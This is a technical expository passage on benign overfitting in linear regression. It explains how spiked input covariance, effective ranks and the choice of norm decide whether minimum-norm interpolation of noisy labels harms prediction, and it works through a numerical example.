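# Spiked covariance and benign overfitting: how the eigenvalues of the input covariance decide whether fitting noisy labels does harm

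## Exact fits to noisy labels, and inputs with a few large directions

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits its training labels exactly, including their random errors, and still predicts new cases about as well as any model could. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and worked out when it happens in linear regression. The answer depends on the covariance of the inputs, which describes how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. Roughly, a few directions of large variance can carry the signal, while a very large number of directions with small variance absorb the errors in the labels. Statisticians call a covariance of this shape spiked.

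The question came from a puzzle that, by Bartlett and colleagues' account, emerged at a Simons Institute programme on machine learning in spring 2017. Classical learning theory guarantees that training error is a fair guide to test error only when the class of models is limited in what it can fit, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026). Models that can fit any labels get no such guarantee, and one textbook passage calls interpolating fits "unlikely to predict future data well at all". Experiments with large neural networks contradicted this expectation. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It fitted completely random labels with 100% training accuracy. The same network, trained on true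 labels without explicit regularisation (a penalty or other device meant to prevent overfitting), classified about 86% of test images correctly. When the researchers randomised only some labels, the network still fitted all of them, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to chance.

In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) found the same behaviour in kernel machines as in neural networks. Kernel machines amount to linear regression on a very large, fixed set of nonlinear functions of the input. On synthetic data where even the best possible classifier errs 15.9% of the time, their exact fits stayed within 5% of that optimum, including after they added more label noise. With 80% of the labels corrupted, exact fits still did well above chance. They also proved that, for smooth kernels, the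 norm of any solution that overfits noisy labels grows nearly exponentially with the amount of data. Most existing error bounds grow with that norm, so they become useless in the cases where the experiments show good results. They recommended understanding simpler models first, and linear regression is the simplest of these.

The puzzle does not arise for every large model. Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, do not count the pretraining of large language models as a typical case, because developers often pass over the data only once or a few times and need not drive the training loss near zero.

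### Linear regression with more coefficients than examples

Each training example pairs an input x, a list of d numbers with mean zero, with a label y. In the linear model

y = xᵀβ + w,

where β is the vector of true coefficients and w is label noise, the part of the label that no function of the input can predict. The noise has mean zero and variance σ². The learner sees n examples and knows neither β nor how much of each label is noise.

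The n training inputs form the rows of a matrix X, and their labels form a vector y. An exact fit, or interpolation, is a coefficient vector b with Xb = y, a system of n equations in d unknowns. When d exceeds n and the training inputs are linearly independent, the system has infinitely many solutions for any labels, even pure noise. Many of these solutions are worthless for prediction. For example, Zhang and colleagues point out that one could pick an exact fit that also reproduces random labels on the test points.

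Most of the theory therefore concerns one solution in particular, the minimum-norm interpolator. Of all exact fits, it has the smallest Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared coefficients), and it has a formula:

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Multiplying β̂ by X gives y, so β̂ fits the data exactly. It is also a weighted sum of the training inputs. Any other exact fit equals β̂ + v for some nonzero v with Xv = 0. This v is perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to β̂, so by Pythagoras the other fit is longer than β̂.

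Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, also arrives at β̂, the shortest exact fit, if the coefficients start at zero, even without an explicit penalty on length. Under squared error, each step changes the coefficients by a weighted sum of the training inputs, with weights proportional to the current prediction errors. Coefficients that start at zero therefore stay in the span of the training inputs, and β̂ is the only exact fit in that span. A nonzero start can add a component perpendicular to all the inputs, which no step changes. Gradient descent then ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) use this standard fact in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* to connect regression with network training. They also note that using different step sizes for different groups of coefficients changes the measure of length that training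 minimises.

A small norm does not by itself explain good predictions. Zhang and colleagues solved the interpolation equations for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2%. Applying a wavelet transform to the images first reduced the error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. Because the transform changed the inputs, the two norms are not directly comparable. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that explanations based on the simplicity of the fitted model, including its low norm, lack a theorem connecting that simplicity to good prediction. This objection is weaker for linear regression, where Bartlett and colleagues do have a theorem. But its conditions are mostly on the covariance, so the norm is at best half of the explanation.

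The choice of norm matters too. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), the large majority of work on linear regression uses the Euclidean norm. For the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

### Covariance, and the two parts of the error

Each entry of the covariance matrix Σ measures how much two input coordinates vary together. If the inputs are plotted as a cloud of points around the origin, the eigenvectors of Σ are the axes of the cloud, and the eigenvalue λ of an axis is the variance of the inputs along it. Suppose the inputs are a person's height and arm span, each centred and scaled to variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The cloud is then a thin ellipse. Its long axis corresponds to overall size and has eigenvalue 1.9, and its short axis corresponds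 to the difference between the two measurements and has eigenvalue 0.1.

These axes are the right coordinates for measuring prediction error. The best possible predictor uses β itself and has expected squared error σ². The excess risk is whatever a model's expected squared test error adds to that. For the minimum-norm interpolator it equals

λ₁(β̂₁ − β₁)² + λ₂(β̂₂ − β₂)² + … + λ_d(β̂_d − β_d)²,

where β̂ⱼ and βⱼ are now the coefficients along the j-th axis. A coefficient that is wrong by 1 costs 1 if the eigenvalue is 1, and 0.0001 if the eigenvalue is 0.0001. Large mistakes are cheap in directions where the inputs hardly vary.

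Putting y = Xβ + w into the formula for β̂ splits the solution in two:

β̂ = Pβ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹w,

where P is the projection onto the span of the training inputs. Averaging over the label noise removes the cross term between the two pieces, and the excess risk becomes an exact sum:

- **Signal error** (bias): βᵀ(I − P)Σ(I − P)β. This is the cost of the part of β that is perpendicular to every training input, about which the data hold no information.
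- **Noise error** (variance): σ² · tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹]. This is the cost of having fitted w.

The noise error does not depend on β, and the signal error does not depend on σ², so we can study them separately. But both depend on the eigenvalues, and a spectrum that is good for one may be bad for the other. For example, if all eigenvalues are equal and d is a hundred times n, the training inputs span only a hundredth of the dimensions, and the interpolator misses on average 99% of the signal, measured by squared length. With so few examples, the interpolator can learn much of the signal only if the signal lies mostly in directions whose eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.

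### Spiked covariance

Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, introduced the spiked model to study principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Its users have to decide how many of those directions are real, but eigenvalues computed from a sample spread out even when the true ones are all equal. Johnstone showed this with a 10 × 10 matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers, whose sample eigenvalues ran from 3.07 down to 0.003. He was motivated by 162 recordings of a single speech sound, "dcl", from about 50 men, with each recording summarised by 256 numbers. Three sample eigenvalues stood clearly above the rest. He therefore considered a covariance with a fixed number of eigenvalues greater than 1 and all the others equal to 1, and called it "spiked".

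The speech data do not quite fit the model they inspired. Johnstone found that the fourth sample eigenvalue, and those down to about the twelfth, were also too large for the remaining true eigenvalues to be equal. A few spikes above a flat remainder is therefore an idealisation, though a useful one. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, list finance, wireless communication and statistical learning among the other fields where a few sample eigenvalues separate from a packed group. They also showed that if the ratio of dimension to sample size tends to c and the bulk eigenvalues equal 1, a spike separates a sample eigenvalue from the others only if the spike exceeds 1 + √c. With a hundred dimensions per example, a spike must be more than eleven times as large as the bulk eigenvalues to produce this separation.

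For regression, it is enough to consider a covariance with k spikes and a flat bulk of many directions that all have the same small eigenvalue ε. Johnstone sets the bulk eigenvalue to 1, but this is only a choice of units, since multiplying every input by a constant doesn't change the predictions of the minimum-norm interpolator. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) treats the case of one spike. Bartlett and colleagues analyse a similar covariance, in which the eigenvalues decay exponentially and the same small amount is added to each, as happens when every input coordinate gets a little independent noise.

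### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning procedures by what happens to their expected test error as the number of training samples n grows to infinity. They added the tempered category because networks trained on noisy image labels had test error that was worse than optimal but not catastrophic.

| | Regression: excess risk tends to | Classification into K classes: error rate tends to |
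|---|---|---|
| Benign | zero | the lowest achievable rate |
| Tempered | a positive constant | a rate between the lowest achievable and chance |
| Catastrophic | infinity | chance, 1 − 1/K |

Copying the label of the nearest training example gives tempered overfitting. Fitting a polynomial of high enough degree to pass through every point gives catastrophic overfitting. Some kernel smoothers whose weight becomes infinite at each training point give benign overfitting. Their fitted curve follows the true function except in a tiny neighbourhood of each example, where it bends sharply to reach the noisy label.

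The terms "benign", "tempered" and "catastrophic" describe limits, so they are defined only once we specify how the dimension and the eigenvalues change as n grows. Mallinar and colleagues keep the task fixed, whereas many results on benign overfitting let the dimension grow with the sample size. For a single problem with a given n, the terms can only be shorthand for an excess risk that is small, moderate or very large compared with σ².

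The tempered row for regression also needs care, because it covers every finite constant. A predictor that always answers zero has a finite excess risk, the null risk βᵀΣβ. A model whose excess risk settles at that level therefore counts as tempered, even though it predicts no better than always answering zero. The classification column avoids this problem by treating chance-level error as catastrophic. In regression, one has to compare the excess risk with the null risk separately.

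### A numerical case

This example has n = 1,000 training points and label noise of variance σ² = 1. The input covariance has ten spikes with eigenvalue 1 and 100,000 bulk directions with eigenvalue ε, so d = 100,010, or about 100 coefficients per training point. The true coefficient vector β lies in the span of the ten spikes, so the null risk equals the squared length of β. The bulk eigenvalue ε is 0.0001, 0.01 or 0.1.

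In all three versions, a single bulk direction has at most a tenth of the variance of a spike. But the bulk eigenvalues add up to a trace T of 10, 1,000 or 10,000, while the spike eigenvalues add up to 10. The bulk's total variance therefore equals that of the spikes at the smallest ε and is a thousand times as large at the largest. The noise error depends on the bulk's effective number of directions, as measured by its effective ranks. The signal error depends on how far the spikes rise above a level called the effective ridge.

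## How the small eigenvalues absorb label noise

The minimum-norm interpolator reproduces every label, so all of the label noise ends up in its coefficients. How much harm this does depends on which coefficients take it up. To trace the noise, use the eigenvectors of the covariance as coordinates and split the columns of X into two blocks: S, the n × k matrix of spike coordinates, and U, the n × (d − k) matrix of bulk coordinates. An exact fit then consists of spike coefficients a and bulk coefficients h with

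Sa + Uh = y.

Only the analysis uses this split. Computing the fit does not require anyone to know the eigenvectors.

### The bulk acts as a ridge penalty

Suppose we fix the spike coefficients a. They leave a residual z = y − Sa, which the bulk coefficients have to fit exactly. By the same formula that gives β̂, the shortest h with Uh = z has squared length

zᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹z.

The n × n matrix UUᵀ is the Gram matrix of the bulk. Its (i, j) entry is the inner product uᵢ·uⱼ between the bulk parts of training inputs i and j.

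When the bulk has many directions, each diagonal entry uᵢ·uᵢ of this matrix is a sum of many small squares, so it stays close to its mean, the bulk trace T. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of products with random signs, which mostly cancel. In the running example with ε = 0.0001, T is 10. The diagonal entries typically differ from 10 by about 0.04, and the off-diagonal entries are about 0.03 in size.

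The off-diagonal entries are small, but there are about n² of them, so together they could still matter. For Gaussian inputs and a flat bulk of m directions, the eigenvalues of UUᵀ lie roughly between T(1 − √(n/m))² and T(1 + √(n/m))², or 8.1 and 12.1 in the example. There, UUᵀ is within about 20% of T times the identity matrix, and the approximation improves as m/n grows.

With UUᵀ ≈ T·I, the squared length needed to fit a residual z is |z|²/T, whatever the pattern of residuals across the examples. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore minimises |a|² + |y − Sa|²/T, or equivalently

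|y − Sa|² + T|a|².

This is ridge regression on the spikes alone, meaning least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the coefficients. The penalty, T, comes from the total variance of the bulk and is not chosen separately. Its effect on a spike depends on how the spike's eigenvalue compares with T/n, the effective ridge κ. The penalty reduces the label noise in the fitted coefficients, but it also shrinks the part that comes from the true coefficients.

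Let â be the ridge solution and e = y − Sâ its residuals. The bulk coefficients that fit these residuals are

ĥ ≈ (e₁u₁ + e₂u₂ + … + eₙuₙ)/T,

a sum of the training inputs' bulk parts, each weighted by its own residual.

Several proofs rest on this decomposition. For example, *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property* (2022) writes the interpolator as a ridge estimator on the top k eigenvectors plus an overfitting component on the rest, and uses this split to derive matching upper and lower bounds on the risk. *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators* (Han and Xu, 2026) goes beyond error bounds and describes the interpolator's whole high-dimensional distribution using a ridge estimator with a positive penalty. The result covers non-Gaussian inputs.

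Conversely, any ridge regression is a minimum-norm interpolation with n extra features, one for each training example, which are zero at test time, as Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) point out in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*. Each extra feature can fit its example's residual without affecting any other prediction. The bulk vectors u₁, …, uₙ act almost like these features. They are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each can fit its own example's residual with little effect on the others. The noise error from the bulk comes from the remaining overlap.

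### What the fitted noise does to a new prediction

Take a new input with spike part s and bulk part u. The interpolator predicts

s·â + [e₁(u₁·u) + e₂(u₂·u) + … + eₙ(uₙ·u)]/T.

If the new input happens to be training input i, then uᵢ·u is about T and the other inner products are close to zero. The bracket adds eᵢ, and the prediction equals the noisy label. If the input is really new, every inner product is small. Each has mean zero and a variance equal to the sum of the squared bulk eigenvalues. The bulk term therefore has mean square |e|²/R_k, where

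R_k = (λₖ₊₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λₖ₊₁² + … + λ_d²).

When k is much smaller than n and the spikes are well above κ, the residuals nearly equal the label noise, so |e|² is about nσ². The bulk then adds σ²n/R_k to the excess risk.

In the running example R_k is 100,000, and an error of 1 in a single training label changes the prediction at a typical new input by about 0.003. A thousand such errors with random signs add up to about 0.1, so the squared error from noise in the bulk is about 0.01. The bulk coefficients give the same result. At ε = 0.0001 their squared length is about 99, but each unit of squared length adds only ε to the squared prediction error, for a total of about 0.01.

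The ridge fit on the spikes also picks up some noise. Estimating one coefficient from n examples by least squares costs σ²/n, and a weak penalty hardly changes this. So k spikes cost about σ²k/n, and the total is

noise error ≈ σ²(k/n + n/R_k).

With more data, the spike term shrinks, but the bulk term grows because a bulk of fixed size has more noise to absorb. In the example, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, compared with a label noise variance of 1.

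When the penalty is not weak, a better approximation sums over all directions:

noise error ≈ (σ²/n) · Σⱼ [λⱼ/(λⱼ + κ)]².

A spike far above κ adds σ²/n to the test error from label noise. A bulk direction far below κ adds σ²nλⱼ²/T², and the bulk contributions sum to σ²n/R_k. The three versions of the example compare as follows.

| Bulk eigenvalue ε | Bulk trace T | Effective ridge κ | Noise error from spikes | Noise error from bulk | Total |
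|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The bulk's contribution to the noise error hardly changes as ε grows, because R_k depends on the number of bulk directions and how equal their eigenvalues are, not on their scale. The spikes' contribution falls only because the ridge penalty shrinks the spike coefficients, including the true signal in them. The version with the strongest bulk therefore has the lowest noise error, but that measure leaves out the error from shrinking the signal.

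### Two effective ranks and the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues

The derivation assumed that UUᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity. A single bulk direction with eigenvalue λ contributes a matrix to UUᵀ that raises one of its eigenvalues by about nλ. For this to be negligible, nλ has to be small compared with T, even for the largest bulk eigenvalue. That is a condition on

r_k = (λₖ₊₁ + … + λ_d)/λₖ₊₁,

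which has to be much larger than n. So r_k tells us whether the eigenvalues after the k-th behave as a bulk at all, and R_k tells us how much noise error they cause if they do. In a flat bulk both simply count the directions. In general r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k².

R₁₀ and r₁₀ can differ a lot. Suppose one of the 100,000 bulk directions in the example had an eigenvalue a hundred times as large as the others. R₁₀ would fall only from 100,000 to about 91,000, but r₁₀ would fall to about 1,000, which is no larger than n. That one direction would roughly double one eigenvalue of UUᵀ. Counting it as an eleventh spike fixes this, because the remaining 99,999 directions form a flat bulk again, but it adds another σ²/n to the error from label noise.

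Bartlett and colleagues place the boundary at k*, the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn. The constants in their theorem, b, c and c₁, are all greater than 1 and depend only on how heavy the tails of the inputs are. In the example with ε = 0.0001, r₀ is 20, r₉ is 11 and r₁₀ is 100,000, so k* is 10 for any b up to 100.

When k* is below n/c₁, the theorem bounds the excess risk from above, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, by

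c·|β|²λ₁·max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)} + c·log(1/δ)·σ_y²·(k*/n + n/R_k*).

Here σ_y² controls the tails of the label noise and equals its variance in the Gaussian case. The bound holds for any δ with log(1/δ) < n/c. The part with |β|² covers the signal error, and later work has sharpened it. The rest covers the noise error, for which the theorem has a matching lower bound: the expected excess risk is at least

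(σ²/c)·(k*/n + n/R_k*).

The expression derived above therefore gives the correct noise error, up to constants, for every covariance whose k* is small compared with n. The theorem does not specify the constants, so it does not by itself establish the figure of 0.02. Calculating the noise error for a particular problem requires the more exact approximations or a simulation.

If k* is at least n/c₁, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/c however large n is. This happens when at least a constant fraction of n directions must count as spikes before the remaining eigenvalues are numerous and equal enough to form a bulk. If no k qualifies, k* is infinite. For instance, if each eigenvalue is half the one before, r_k stays near 2 until the last few eigenvalues. The noise error also stays above a constant multiple of σ² when all the eigenvalues are equal and d = n. Bartlett and colleagues note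 that with Gaussian inputs, the n eigenvalues of XXᵀ are then at most a constant times n. The noise error is σ² times the sum of their reciprocals, which is therefore at least a constant.

Bartlett and colleagues show that the choice of k changes the answer by at most a constant factor. For any k that is small compared with n and satisfies r_k ≥ bn, the bulk trace is within a constant factor of the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which does not depend on k.

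### What the proof needs from the data

The proof splits the noise error by eigenvector. Let zⱼ be the j-th column of X, rescaled to variance 1, so that XXᵀ = Σⱼ λⱼzⱼzⱼᵀ. Then

noise error = σ² · Σⱼ λⱼ² zⱼᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²zⱼ.

For a bulk direction, |zⱼ|² is about n, and the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is at least a constant times T. Each term is therefore at most of order nλⱼ²/T², and their sum is at most of order n/R_k.

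For a spike this estimate is far too large, because zⱼ itself makes XXᵀ large in its own direction. The proof therefore removes the spike from the matrix. If A is XXᵀ without the term λⱼzⱼzⱼᵀ, a standard matrix identity turns the spike's contribution into

λⱼ² zⱼᵀA⁻²zⱼ / (1 + λⱼ zⱼᵀA⁻¹zⱼ)².

The numerator is about λⱼ²n/T² and the denominator is about (1 + λⱼn/T)², so the ratio is at most about 1/n, no matter how large the spike is. The same formula gives the lower bound for each direction.

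Bartlett and colleagues assume that the rescaled coordinates of an input along the eigenvectors are independent and sub-Gaussian, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Because the coordinates are independent, zⱼ is independent of A, so the proof can treat A as fixed while averaging over zⱼ. The tail condition keeps |zⱼ|² near n and the eigenvalues of the bulk Gram matrix within a constant factor of T, except with probability that falls exponentially in n.

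They also assume that inputs and labels have mean zero, which removes the need for an intercept, and that the label noise is sub-Gaussian given the input. The sub-Gaussian assumption yields the high-probability upper bound. It also implies that the average label is exactly linear in the input, so the noise has mean zero at every input and the cross term between signal and noise averages to zero. The lower bound requires the noise variance to be at least σ² at every input, since otherwise there might be no noise to fit. The training inputs must still span n dimensions after any one eigenvector is removed, which guarantees that an exact fit exists and that A is invertible.

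Jointly Gaussian inputs and labels with mean zero satisfy all of these conditions if the covariance has more than n nonzero eigenvalues. For other distributions, independence is the hardest condition to meet. Muthukumar and colleagues observe that it is impossible when the features are functions of a lower-dimensional input, as in kernel methods. Bartlett and colleagues say that, for this reason, their theorem does not apply to the linear approximation of very wide neural networks.

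### The least that any exact fit can cost

Perhaps some other interpolator would do much better than the shortest one. Muthukumar and colleagues computed the limit. Let b now be any coefficient vector that fits the data, so that Xb = Xβ + w. Then X(b − β) = w, and the error b − β has to reproduce the noise on the training inputs. Write t = Σ^{1/2}(b − β), whose squared length is the excess risk, and let Z = XΣ^{−1/2} be the data rescaled to variance 1 in every direction. The requirement becomes Zt = w, and the shortest t that meets it gives

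excess risk ≥ wᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹w.

When d is much larger than n, ZZᵀ is close to d times the identity, and the minimum is about σ²n/d, which does not depend on the eigenvalues of the covariance. For Gaussian inputs the average of the minimum is exactly σ²n/(d − n − 1), which is 0.0101 in the running example. With only 2,000 bulk directions it would be 0.99, so every exact fit would have an average excess risk of at least 0.99, nearly the label noise variance. If d grows in proportion to n, the minimum tends to a positive constant, and no exact fit can be benign.

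At ε = 0.0001, about half of the total noise error of 0.020 is an unavoidable result of fitting the noise. The other half comes from estimating ten spike coefficients, and a least-squares fit to the spikes alone would also have this error, even though it doesn't interpolate. At ε = 0.1 the noise error is almost at the minimum, but only because the interpolator barely fits the spikes.

The minimum is only a benchmark, because an interpolator that always attained it would need to know β. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that the lower bound holds well beyond the Gaussian case, although it weakens to order σ²n/(d ln n) when the features are assumed only to be bounded. Their matching upper bound requires Gaussian or independent sub-Gaussian features.

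They also give an example where the effect of the noise can be worked out by hand. Take n evenly spaced points on an interval, and use as features d waves of increasing frequency, with d a multiple of n. Two waves whose frequencies differ by a multiple of n agree at all n points, so each low-frequency wave belongs to a group of d/n waves that are identical on the training data. To fit pure noise, the minimum-norm solution divides each coefficient equally within its group. Each wave gets n/d of the original coefficient, so the sum of squares over the group falls to n/d of its former value. Between the training points the waves are uncorrelated, so their errors do not reinforce one another, and the noise error is σ²n/d.

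### Other norms

The noise spreads thinly over many coefficients because the fit minimises the Euclidean norm. If the fit instead minimises the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute coefficients, subject to Xb = y, the problem is a linear programme. Its solution generally has exactly n nonzero coefficients, however large d is, so all the noise is concentrated on n features.

Muthukumar and colleagues analyzed the resulting noise error when all eigenvalues equal 1. For a fixed set of n features, it would be at least a constant multiple of σ². The ℓ1 solution can use whichever n of the d features suit the noise best, but this improves the bound only by a logarithmic factor, so the excess risk is still at least of order σ²/ln(d/n). In their simulations with pure-noise labels, the error of the ℓ1 solution fell very slowly as d grew, while the lowest error possible for any interpolator dropped quickly.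 Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one feature at a time, did no better than the ℓ1 solution.

For Gaussian inputs, the logarithmic rate is exact. Kur and Pathak (2026) recount in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* that researchers had conjectured the ℓ1 error would not vanish. Wang and colleagues refuted this in 2022, showing that the error is σ²/ln(d/n) to leading order if β is sparse enough. Kur and Pathak obtained the same bound with a different, geometric proof, also for Gaussian inputs. With a hundred coefficients per example, the leading term is about 0.22σ², compared with 0.01σ² for the best possible interpolator. Halving the leading term would require squaring d/n, from 100 to 10,000.

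Even this slow improvement depends on the Gaussian assumption. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* considers inputs whose coordinates are each plus or minus a fixed number with equal probability. With suitable noise, the excess risk of the ℓ1 solution grows at least in proportion to σ² log n, with constant probability. In a small simulation in the same paper, with 75 examples and 2,000 cosine features of decreasing size, the ℓ1 fit is clearly worse than the Euclidean one.

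The ℓ1 norm does have an advantage, which is that it can find a sparse signal without any spikes in the covariance. Muthukumar and colleagues combine the two norms. They first estimate β with a sparse method that does not interpolate, and then fit what is left over with the smallest Euclidean correction. If β has k nonzero entries, the excess risk of this hybrid is of order

σ²·k ln(d/k)/n + σ²n/d,

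and no interpolator can improve on that order in general. The sparse method has to find the k relevant features from the data, which accounts for the factor ln(d/k). With a spiked covariance and a signal in the spikes, the plain minimum-norm interpolator avoids that factor, because the inputs already single out the right directions.

The ℓq norms, which add up the q-th powers of the absolute coefficients, cover the cases between and beyond these two. They matter in practice because optimisers other than gradient descent can favour solutions that make them small. In some regimes Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, converges to the exact fit whose largest absolute coefficient is smallest, which is the case q = ∞. The argument with spikes and bulk still holds for q above 1, because the ℓq length needed to fit a residual z with the bulk is nearly proportional to the Euclidean length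 of z if the bulk is large enough. The interpolator then behaves on the spikes like a least-squares fit with an ℓq penalty.

The required size of the bulk depends strongly on q. For a flat bulk of m directions and q between 1 and 2, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* requires m to be much larger than n^(q′/2), where 1/q + 1/q′ = 1. With n = 1,000, that means far more than 1,000 directions for q = 2, 32,000 for q = 1.5 and 32 million for q = 1.25. The 100,000 bulk directions of the running example are plenty for the Euclidean norm but far too few for q = 1.25. At q = ∞ the number of directions is no obstacle, but the bulk's variance is, because εm² has to be much smaller than n and is a million even at ε = 0.0001. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so a problem that violates them may still have a small excess risk.

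Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, reached similar conditions in October 2026 with much weaker assumptions on the data. For q up to 2, the noise needs only a bounded fourth moment, and the independent coordinates of the inputs need slightly more than 2q′ moments. Their counterpart of R_k is

R* = (Σ λⱼ^{q′/2})² / Σ λⱼ^{q′},

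with sums over the bulk. It reduces to R_k when q = 2, and the noise term vanishes when nσ²/R* tends to zero. They also have a version in which coordinates may depend on one another within the spikes and within the bulk, as long as the two blocks are independent. There the noise term involves the counterpart of r_k instead, which can be much smaller than R* when q is below 2, so the bound is weaker.

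Both papers study the regime where the bulk is large enough for the fit to look Euclidean, and there the ℓq norm can no longer pick out a sparse signal. Donhauser and colleagues had studied the opposite regime in 2022, with equal eigenvalues and a single nonzero coefficient. As Adamczak and colleagues recount, in that setting with d = n² and q slightly above 1, the excess risk falls nearly as fast as σ²/n, whereas the risk of the ℓ1 solution falls only as fast as σ²/log n. In the large-bulk regime, the conditions of Adamczak and colleagues can hold for equal eigenvalues only if the signal shrinks to zero.

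## How much of the signal survives

Each training label is the sum of signal and noise, and an exact fit has to reproduce the whole sum. A bulk that absorbs label noise therefore absorbs signal too.

### Survival and contamination

The example Muthukumar and colleagues used for noise also shows exactly how much signal is lost. Its n training points are evenly spaced, so the d waves fall into groups of d/n that agree at every training point. Suppose the true function is the constant 1 and the labels contain no noise. Every wave in the constant's group equals 1 at all n points, so any coefficients in the group that add up to 1 fit the labels. As with noise, the minimum-norm solution splits the coefficient equally, so each wave gets n/d. With 100 waves per training point, the constant gets a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 1. The other 99 waves in its group also get 0.01 each, though they are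 not part of the true function.

Muthukumar and colleagues call the fraction of the true coefficient that remains its survival. They call the square root of the sum of the squared spurious coefficients the contamination, and describe the signal as "bleeding" from one into the other. Between the training points the waves are uncorrelated, so the errors from the two effects add. The missing part of the constant contributes 0.99², or 0.980, and the contamination contributes 99 × 0.01², or 0.0099. The total error is 0.99, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. In general, the signal error is 1 − n/d times the null risk.

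Random inputs behave the same way. In a simulation with 5,000 examples, Gaussian features of equal variance and 500 nonzero coefficients, Muthukumar and colleagues found that the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator approached the null risk as they added features. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) proved this convergence in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. When the eigenvalues are equal, adding enough features to make the noise harmless also removes the signal from the predictions.

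Unequal eigenvalues change the split. For a wave with eigenvalue λ to contribute α times its unit-variance version, it needs a squared coefficient of α²/λ, so waves with large eigenvalues are cheap to use. The minimum-norm solution then divides the constant's coefficient in proportion to the eigenvalues. If the constant has eigenvalue λ and the other eigenvalues in its group add up to κ, the survival is

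λ/(λ + κ).

For a flat bulk with trace T, each of the n groups holds about 1/n of the trace, so κ is about T/n. The learned fraction of the signal is then the same as in ridge regression on the spikes with penalty T.

The eigenvalues determine these fractions, whatever the labels are. Muthukumar and colleagues compare their effect to a strong prior in favour of some directions. In one of their examples, this prior arises without any deliberate weighting. Each of the d features equals 1 plus independent noise of variance 0.01, and the true function is again a constant. The direction that averages the features then has eigenvalue about d, while the bulk trace is only about 0.01d. With ten training examples, about 99.9% of the constant survives however many features there are, and the test error falls as d grows.

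### The bounds of Tsigler and Bartlett

Random inputs have no exact groups, so a general result has to work with the eigenvalues alone. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, proved one for any split into k spikes and a bulk. Up to constants, and with high probability, the signal error of the minimum-norm interpolator is at most

Σ_{j>k} λⱼβⱼ² + (T/n)² · Σ_{j≤k} βⱼ²/λⱼ,

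and the noise error is at most of order σ²(k/n + n/R_k), as before.

The sum over j > k is the full null risk of the signal in the bulk, so the bound allows for losing all of that signal. Along a spike, the signal energy, or null risk, is λβ², and the bound multiplies it by (κ/λ)², where κ = T/n. A ridge penalty of T gives nearly the same factor when λ is much larger than κ. A spike with λ = 100κ loses about a ten-thousandth of its signal energy.

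In the running example with ε = 0.0001, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues bounds the signal error by a constant times 0.14|β|², while Tsigler and Bartlett bound it by a constant times 0.0001|β|². Tsigler and Bartlett also make weaker assumptions. The rescaled inputs must be sub-Gaussian as vectors, but their coordinates need not be independent, so the result covers many kernel regressions, such as those with polynomial kernels on bounded data.

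The theorem requires that, with high probability, the largest eigenvalue of the bulk's Gram matrix UUᵀ be at most some factor L times the smallest. This condition replaces independence. The signal bound includes a factor of L⁴ and the noise bound a factor of L². In the running example L is about 1.5, so the factors are about 5 and 2. If the eigenvalues fall quickly and there is no explicit penalty, L can be huge for every choice of k. Tsigler and Bartlett do not expect their bound to be sharp in that case.

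Tightness also depends on where one draws the line between spikes and bulk. Their lower bound on the signal error, again up to constants, is

Σⱼ λⱼβⱼ² · [κ/(λⱼ + κ)]².

The lower bound averages over random signs of the true coefficients. It assumes that, with high probability, the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is at least a constant fraction of T when any single bulk direction is left out. The upper bound is (1 + κ/λ)² times the lower bound along a spike with eigenvalue λ, and (1 + λ/κ)² times it along a bulk direction. Both factors are at most 4 if every spike lies above κ and every bulk eigenvalue below it, which holds when k is the smallest value for which r_k exceeds n.

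At ε = 0.0001 this rule gives k = 10, and the signal error is of order 0.0001|β|². At ε = 0.01, r₀ is 1,010, which exceeds n, so the rule gives k = 0 and counts the spikes as part of the bulk. The upper expression is the full null risk |β|², and the lower one is 0.25|β|². We therefore cannot tell from bounds of this kind whether a model has learned half of each coefficient or nothing.

### One equation for the whole risk

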